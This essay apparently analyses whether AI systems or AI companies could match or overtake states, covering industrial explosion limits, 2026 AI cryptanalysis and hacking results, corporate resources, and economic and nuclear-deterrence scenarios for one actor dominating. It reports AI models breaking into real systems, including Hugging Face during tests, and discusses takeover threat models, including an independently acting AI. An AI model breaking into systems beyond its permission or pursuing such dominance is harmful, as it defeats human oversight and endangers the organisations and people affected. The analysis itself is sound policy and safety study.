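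Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a similar criticism of predictions about specific technologies. Cotra, for example, expects that a population of superhuman AIs could, within a year or two, invent spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI considers it plausible that automating AI research would soon produce AI far better than human experts. But the rest of the prediction assumes that a shortage of excellent workers is mainly what holds technology back, and few people have examined that assumption. How hard a technology is to develop probably also depends on the technology itself, as a nuclear weapon is likely much harder to develop than an axe even for excellent workers.

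Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long the AI would need and what resources it would use. Such work has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

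Missile defence would be one technology to study for its effect on rivalry between states. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear-armed state with truly effective defences could strike first without fear of retaliation. An estimate of how many years of average progress AI could produce does not show whether AI could build such defences.

### Robots that build robots

If a shortage of laboratories and factories holds AI back, AI could help build more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to lead to an *industrial explosion*, in which machines make more machines and industry grows faster and faster.

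The process would probably start with human workers, because AI is likely to be able to do mental work before robots can do physical work. AI could give people instructions through a phone or headset. Proponents estimate that this could double each manual worker's output, that better management could triple firms' output, and that the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which proponents round down to ten. The gain would happen only once, because people can work only so fast.

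Robots could then take over the physical work, including building more robots, so the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. The table compares several estimates of how quickly the number of robots could double.

| Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots |
| 2 years | Output of American factories compared with their equipment |
| About 1 year | The same factories, with AI running them much better |
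| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions |
| Weeks | A simple solar power system that robots build |
| Days | Fruit flies in ideal conditions |

The two-year figure comes from dividing the value of American manufacturers' buildings and equipment in 2022, about $5.4 trillion, by the value they added that year, about $2.6 trillion. If everything they made had been more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Another method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price at a skilled manual worker's wage. The result is about a year, after allowing for shortages of other equipment and for cheap AI labour.

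These estimates may be too optimistic. Factories also need mines and power stations, which generally require more equipment per dollar of output. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though they expected rapid improvement.

Robots would also have to become cheaper. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall in the average price of industrial robots from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price halved about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. But prices often depend more on how much manufacturers have produced than on how much time has passed. Solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976, while the world's solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so their price halved with roughly every two doublings of capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, growth would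 speed up as factories made more of them.

The shortest doubling times are the least certain. Damon Binder's solar design assumes that robot labour is already abundant and covers only energy production. Animals show that complex things can multiply within days or weeks, but Epoch AI considers them weak evidence about machines.

Even if physical inputs took a year to double, the ceiling on output in Kording and Marinescu's equation would only delay growth. Inputs would grow tenfold in 3.3 years, and the ceiling would rise with them. If doubling took six years, the same growth would take 20 years, giving rivals much longer to catch up. The builders would also need land, minerals and permits, and governments control access to most of these. If a government refused access in order to hold AI back, the stop would be imposed rather than practical.

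### Technologies that levelled off

Airliners stopped getting faster more than sixty years ago. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour, and today's airliners are no faster. Higher speed was technically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger, and airlines couldn't make the higher speed pay. Governments also restricted supersonic flight. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise.

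The clock speed of computer processors, the number of steps they take each second, reached a technical limit. It rose about 760-fold between Intel's 8086 chip of 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, but has less than doubled since. Higher clock speeds would have produced too much heat, so designers instead put several processors on each chip. Kording and Marinescu note that computers continued to become about twice as fast every two years.

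Aviation also kept growing, from about 100 million airline passengers in 1960 to more than 4 billion a year now. In both industries, one measure levelled off while people found other ways to expand what the technology could do. The intelligence of a single AI model might level off in the same way while companies run more copies and give them better tools.

General intelligence also has more uses than speed, and it can help remove the obstacles to its own use. A faster airliner does not help engineers design the next one, but a more intelligent AI could help them design robots and plan experiments. A practical stop would last only if this help failed against every obstacle.

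The speed of airliners levelled off well below what engineers could achieve, and extra intelligence might likewise become too expensive for the benefit it brings. Military rivals may be willing to pay for a small advantage, but even air forces largely stopped seeking higher top speeds after the 1970s. They invested instead in stealth, sensors and missiles, which made their aircraft more dangerous but no faster.

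## Today's AI systems and companies compared with states

In 2026 AI produced major results in code-breaking and hacking, where state agencies have long been among the strongest. These results now make it possible to compare AI with states in both fields without relying on projections. Company accounts and national statistics allow a rougher comparison of money and energy.

### Cryptography

Governments have sometimes been years ahead of everyone else in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line. American academics reinvented it a few years later, and GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997.

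The table shows what AI did and did not break in the second half of 2026.

| Target | In use? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, smallest version | No | Broken, in a few hours of computing |
| HAWK, two larger versions | No | Much weaker, but still impractical to attack |
| AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher | No | Faster attack, with no effect on full AES |
| US standards based on lattices | Yes | Theoretical attack on related problems, standards not broken |
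| Algorithms the companies have not named | Yes | Weaker, but no immediate threat |

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, which Universiteit Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes as experimental. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's cryptography. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

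According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps for the smallest version of HAWK, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the next smallest. An ordinary computer can do 2³⁸ steps (about 275 billion), but a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten million years to do 2¹⁰⁸. The designers withdrew HAWK anyway, before the end of July.

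A state could easily have paid for this attack. The Washington Post published a leaked US intelligence budget that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) $10.8 billion for 2013, or about $100,000 every five minutes. The more important change is how little time the work took from human experts, who are scarce even in large countries.

AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's result attacked one of these reduced versions. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, points out that this result is harder to check than the attack on HAWK, which anyone can run to see whether it recovers the key. A computer can check the AES proof, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem states what was intended.

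On 30 November Anthropic published further results, this time on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The main US standards for resisting quantum computers rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. An unreleased Claude model found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some related problems. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to use it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the standards, but it expects the attack to improve. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic believes the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

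On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the most important result for the comparison with states, and also the most secret, since the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards, and the companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

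Governments already knew, and on 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. However, it and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

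Outsiders can only guess which algorithms are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography. But according to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Both could be right, since an attack can greatly weaken a method without becoming practical, as with the larger versions of HAWK.

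The NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of the world's most experienced code-breaking agencies. If a discovery was new to GCHQ, AI has probably reached the level of the best state agencies in at least some of this work. However, another agency may have found the same weakness earlier and kept it secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

But breaking a cipher yields intelligence only to someone who has the encrypted messages. State agencies tap cables, run satellites and can order telephone companies to cooperate. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. AI companies see what their customers send them but have no comparable means of collecting other people's traffic.

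The advantage also shrinks as people replace the vulnerable methods. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Governments will take longer to finish. The NCSC wants the most important British systems to switch by the end of 2030, and a US order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to switch completely. Messages that an adversary has already stored will stay vulnerable.

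### Cyber operations

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI can break into simulated networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

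AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A Russian news report on the test, Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* (2026), states that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $50,000, which many criminal groups could pay.

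The test used models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so members of the public could not expect the same help from them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC still called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model, Astra. On 1 September it said that Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework used this category for models that could attack many well-protected real systems without human help. A few days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months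 to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Some AI models have accidentally broken into real organisations. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models used basic means in most of these cases. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how poorly many organisations protect themselves than of state-level skill.

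Criminals' use of AI has so far been less impressive than AI's performance in tests. In late September there was still no clear surge in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise", with attackers working faster, more cheaply and more persistently. But it found that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their AI tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

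This is consistent with AISI's results, because most of these attackers did not use the models AISI tested. They relied largely on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best models could probably do more than the attacks of autumn 2026 showed, and open models may catch up with them. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

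States still carry out most of the most serious cyberattacks. Britain deals with about four nationally significant incidents a week, and The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that investigators trace the majority to hostile governments. A government can spend years on one target and combine hacking with spies and other sources of information. The Stuxnet attack, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had first tested it on centrifuges of the same type. An AI might now be able to write such software, but it would not have the centrifuges to test it on.

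Defence is harder to compare. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's AI can make mistakes and try again, whereas a mistake by a defender's AI might shut down a hospital's computers. If Chismon is right, AI could reduce a state's security without giving any AI company the power of a state.

### Money and electricity

The largest AI companies have the income of a small country's government. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, the company would bring in $68 billion a year, well above what the government of Bangladesh collects from more than 170 million people.

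| Quantity | AI | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per year | $68 billion (Anthropic, at its latest quarterly rate) | $5.2 trillion (US federal government, fiscal 2025) |
| Spending | $895 billion (Anthropic's commitments for all future years) | $7 trillion (US federal government, fiscal 2025 alone) |
| Electricity per year | 485 terawatt-hours (all data centres, 2025) | More than 10,000 terawatt-hours (China, 2025) |

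The US federal government spends about $19 billion a day, more than Anthropic earns in a quarter. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 76-fold to match the government's. Anthropic's revenue is growing far faster than any state's, but its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% during 2026.

The $895 billion is the total Anthropic has promised to pay in the future, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces in 2024 alone. If Anthropic's payments fell evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, which is close to Germany's military spending in 2024 and more than Anthropic earns in a year at its present rate.

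Governments and companies also raise money differently. A government can tax, borrow against future taxes or, if it has its own currency, create money. Anthropic has to win customers or persuade investors, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. If it could not pay its suppliers, they could sue. The commitments are also almost entirely for computing power, while a national budget has to pay for soldiers, judges, roads and pensions. They reflect how much growth Anthropic expects and are a poor measure of the resources it controls now.

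AI compares more favourably with states in electricity use. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts the consumption of the world's data centres at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly as much as France or Germany uses. That is under 5% of China's consumption and about 12% of the United States'. The figure includes computing for video, banking and email, so AI's own share is smaller. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that the total would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That would be about a quarter of current US consumption.

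No single actor controls those data centres. They belong to many competing companies in dozens of countries, and most buy their electricity from someone else.

### What states have and AI lacks

AI companies have no territory, so every data centre stands on land where some government can inspect, close or seize it. A company can reduce this risk by building in several countries, but it then has to satisfy each government.

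AI companies have security guards but no armies, while the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and China about 2 million. Armed forces already use AI for planning and targeting, but that adds to the power of the states that command those forces.

A company depends on state courts to protect its ownership of its chips, software and contracts. If a state breaks a contract with a company, the company usually has to sue in that state's own courts. States can also tax, so their income doesn't depend on selling a product people want, while an AI company that fell behind its competitors could lose most of its revenue within a year or two.

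Governments and the utilities they regulate control most of the power supply. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, such as data centres, to cut their consumption if the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Some AI companies are building their own gas power stations, which makes them less dependent on the grid, but they still need pipelines, fuel suppliers and permits.

### Component by component

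The table compares AI in late 2026 with one large country. "AI" here means the systems together with the companies that run them. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Component | Where AI is strong | What it lacks | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Cryptography and parts of mathematics | Reliable judgement on open-ended work, laboratories | Near or above in a few fields, below overall |
| Industry | Fast-growing revenue, data centres | Mines, factories and most of its own power supply | Far below |
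| Intelligence | Finding weaknesses in ciphers and networks | Cable taps, satellites and spies | Near in analysis, far below in collection |
| Force | Breaking into computer networks | Soldiers, weapons and a deterrent | Near in some cyber attacks, far below otherwise |
| Legal authority | None | Courts, police and the right to tax | None |

AI would compare more favorably with a small state. Few of the world's nearly 200 countries have an agency that could have found the weaknesses announced in December, and many have smaller budgets than Anthropic. But even the smallest country has courts and the right to tax, and Anthropic has neither.

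The table also makes AI look stronger than it is by treating it as one actor. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other, other companies make their chips, and others own many of the data centres. A government can direct its spies, soldiers, tax collectors and judges towards one aim. Someone would first have to bring these companies under common control to use all of AI's strengths together.

Strength in one component of power is worth less without the others because an opponent can attack where the actor is weak. Even if a company had the best hackers in the world, a state could cut off its electricity and imprison its staff. States also already buy from AI companies, so much of the gain in code-breaking and hacking is likely to add to the power of governments that have the other components too.

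The British East India Company began as a trading firm and gained the powers of a state. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it used the money to pay for an army. By the early nineteenth century that army had more than 200,000 soldiers, more than most European states had. The company needed decades, and the cooperation of many Indian bankers and soldiers, to acquire the taxes, territory and troops that turned its commercial strength into state power. An AI company would need similar help, or machines that could do the same work.

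## Economic and military analyses of one actor overtaking all states

A country or company that led in AI might dominate the world by outgrowing every rival economically, or by developing weapons they could not resist. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined the economic route in an August 2025 essay. A country could take this route without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, so its rivals might have no obvious moment to resist.

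### Accelerating growth

Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

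Davidson illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic equation for economies that don't trade with each other:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace of growth. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is current output, so an economy eight times as large has eight times the growth rate. The table shows what happens to economies with starting outputs of 8 and 1.

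| k × t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 0.12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

This is Ord's basic equation with r equal to 2, which is a strong assumption. If r were 1.2, the ratio would be only about 15 when the larger economy reached 40. If r were 1, the ratio would stay at 8.

Even a modest lead could grow very large. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year. The leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates and both economies follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as the other.

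### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other tend to grow together, so a trading bloc's size matters more than any one country's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every other country formed a single bloc without it, Davidson's equation implies that the American share would fall to about 8% by the time the bloc had grown fivefold.

Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks a leader in AI could reach that level, because Britain's share of world output once rose eightfold. An eightfold rise in output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 72% of the world total, or China two thirds. The United States and its main allies already produce just over half, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a bloc.

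A leader that stopped trading would also have to make everything it needed. No country can produce advanced chips alone, because the supply chain runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. If the leader still had more than half of the remaining world output, it could outgrow the others, and an economy that doubled every year would soon make up the loss. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

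Davidson is not persuaded by this objection, but his example assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally. A bloc that included the Netherlands and Taiwan would keep ASML and TSMC, while the United States would have to replace both. But ASML depends on American parts, so it is hard to know which side would lose more.

### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved with more computing power to produce them. Davidson believes the graph alone made similar models much easier for others to build. Foreign buyers can also take apart a robot or a phone to see how it works.

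The leader's own companies would spread its technology further. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping foreign firms build robots. If they helped German firms do this in German factories, those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks such an effort would be most likely if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

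Critics of the essay replied that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took a rival six months to copy would be fifty years out of date by normal standards. Human spies would also have fewer secrets to steal if AI did all the research.

Davidson answered that rivals would have AI of their own, or could rent the leader's, so they would copy faster too. He accepted that a six-month gap might be too wide to close while AI software was improving explosively. But he expected that improvement to slow eventually, letting rivals catch up in AI while the leader was still building its factories. The dispute is partly about how fast the leader could build them.

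The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of them could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away.

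He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world if it produced more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, and made a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, though few governments have managed anything like this in peacetime.

### Resources in space

A leader might also claim resources that nobody yet uses. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. Davidson leaves open whether a country could turn a small lead into such a monopoly. A country with 60% of the world's output might claim only 60% of the new resources, but he finds it plausible that whoever moved first could take nearly everything.

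Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Other countries can catch up once technology reaches its limits. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, the others combined will still have only a ninth as much.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it includes no way to stop one that does. For now, distance and construction time are bigger obstacles than the treaty, so space matters more to how long AI could stay dominant than to whether it becomes dominant.

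### Could one company do it?

Davidson finds it "surprisingly plausible", though unlikely, that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips.

The company would then control almost all of the world's most capable mental labour, but it would own few factories or machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much to buy. The company would instead have to build machines that could build more machines before its rivals caught up.

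Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months. If the machines double every month, they are worth $512 trillion at the end, more than the rest of the world owns. If they double once a year, which Davidson thought more likely soon after AGI, they are worth only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. At that rate, they would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion.

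Even the starting sum is large. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic would take almost 15 years to earn $1 trillion.

In a later revision of the essay, Davidson says he now thinks the calculation should start from the much more capable AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which might design faster-growing machines. This raised his estimate of the company's chances, though in later discussion he said he would still bet against it. His favourable case gives the company a six-month lead, $250 billion of machines and a doubling time that starts at about a month and then falls. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion the rest of the world has. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the machines would have to double about every 17 days.

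Some readers replied that a company would need much less than $400 trillion, since many existing buildings and machines would be of little use in an economy of robots. Davidson countered that the company would need help from firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a competitor to catch up. One critic thought superintelligent AI could find ways to bypass these firms. The company would also need its own government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that could supply an army, and governments have usually been quick to notice such buildups.

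### How a few months could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, AI first speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop and mass-produce weapons that can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself.

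The doctrine's best-known proponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that, if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expects the resulting military advantage to work even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would improve missile defence and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, he also expects superintelligent AI to find an opponent's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure whether he is right.

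In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly write that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. If AI makes military technology advance ten times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That is useful, but armies have often beaten opponents whose equipment was five years newer. If technology advances a hundred times faster, the same lead equals fifty years, and an air force from 1976 would stand little chance against one from 2026. A lead of months could therefore be decisive only if progress is close to the faster pace, in factories and weapons tests as well as in computer research.

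### Why nuclear weapons might still protect states

The strongest case against the dominance doctrine comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Before 1945, a country this weak would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

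Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival. Faster economic growth or better drones would not change this.

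To escape this situation, a leader in AI would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would need to hit submarines, aircraft, mobile launchers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so an AI, however intelligent, would have little evidence for estimating its chance of success.

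An attacker needs a very high success rate against each weapon to have a good chance of destroying them all. If an opponent has 300 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all is about 5%. It rises to 74% if the chance for each is 99.9%, and to 97% if it is 99.99%. In reality the chances are not independent, since a submarine carries many weapons and a single faulty assumption could make the whole attack fail.

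Fearon also considers attacks on the computers and radio links that control nuclear weapons. States can separate these systems from other networks, and a successful cyberattack might disable the weapons only temporarily. Separating them looks more urgent now than in 2025, since the NSA chief has said that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems. The cryptography discoveries of December 2026 are also a concern, but Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes to ordinary encryption. If senders use each code only once, no mathematical discovery can break it.

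In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key limit on what even a technologically superior state can impose. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, an online summary of the interview, gives the example of a first strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal. China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so about 30 would survive such a strike, and few leaders would accept losing even a handful of cities.

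### Whether cheap engineering could undo deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is the most detailed recent reply. Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a successful first strike are mainly financial. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build, and only the country with the best AI would benefit fully. The table lists his main proposals alongside countermeasures, mostly from Fearon.

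| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | How the defender might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | Decoys, submarines hidden in inland lakes |
| Find mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | More launchers, decoys |
| Strike before the defender can launch | Faster missiles, cyberattacks that confuse warning systems | Isolated computers, a higher state of alert |
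| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in space | Missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes, smuggled bombs |

Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which could weaken the moral taboo against it.

Pimpale's argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state can keep its deterrent by building more missiles. Pimpale suggests that AI might cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, which would reverse the advantage. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor only to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

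Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale cites the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of this for free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and suppliers. Pimpale gives one promising example, a satellite navigation device that can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If most components were like that, a tenfold saving would be realistic, but he does not show that they are.

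A country with a much larger economy could also win despite a bad exchange ratio by outspending its rival. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't stop a Russian nuclear attack. A country with 99% of world output, as in Davidson's scenario, might be able to. Fearon is probably right that economic size gives little protection from nuclear weapons at today's ratios, but his argument is weaker for an economy a hundred times the size of its rival's.

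Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and rivals would see the launches and have time to respond. The United States plans to launch the first of its radar satellites of this kind in 2028. Russia responded to American missile defences long before they could have stopped a Russian attack, developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can intercept. A lead of months would therefore be unlikely to end deterrence unless AI could also build whole industries in months. If the lead lasted for a decade, the outcome would be much less certain.

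Other specialists are also sceptical of a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the probability that a country with the only superintelligence would gain one below 10%. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires meeting many difficult technical conditions at once. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about AI transforming deterrence and cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example.

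Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less willing to rule out that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies to any prediction about superintelligence, including that it would succeed.

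### What deterrence would leave unprotected

If anything limits AI to roughly the power of a state in practice, it is probably nuclear deterrence. AI could keep improving, and the country that controlled it could keep getting richer, while other nuclear powers remained too dangerous to conquer. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The country leading in AI might be able to dominate most of the others, except those with a nuclear ally willing to take risks for them.

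Nuclear deterrence would not preserve a country's rank. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as almost totally disempowered if its Communist Party loses power or if the country is no longer a great power. China could lose great-power status without a war. North Korea is safe from invasion but has very little influence over the rest of the world, and a much larger country could end up in the same position if a rival outgrew it.

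Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose. In a conflict between states, rivals can threaten the leading state's cities, but an AI system acting on its own might not care about them. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts independently. Such a system would still need power stations, chips and people to maintain them, so a nuclear war could destroy it too. That threat would be a weaker deterrent if robots could rebuild what the system needed, or if much of its industry were in space.

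### Three historical comparisons

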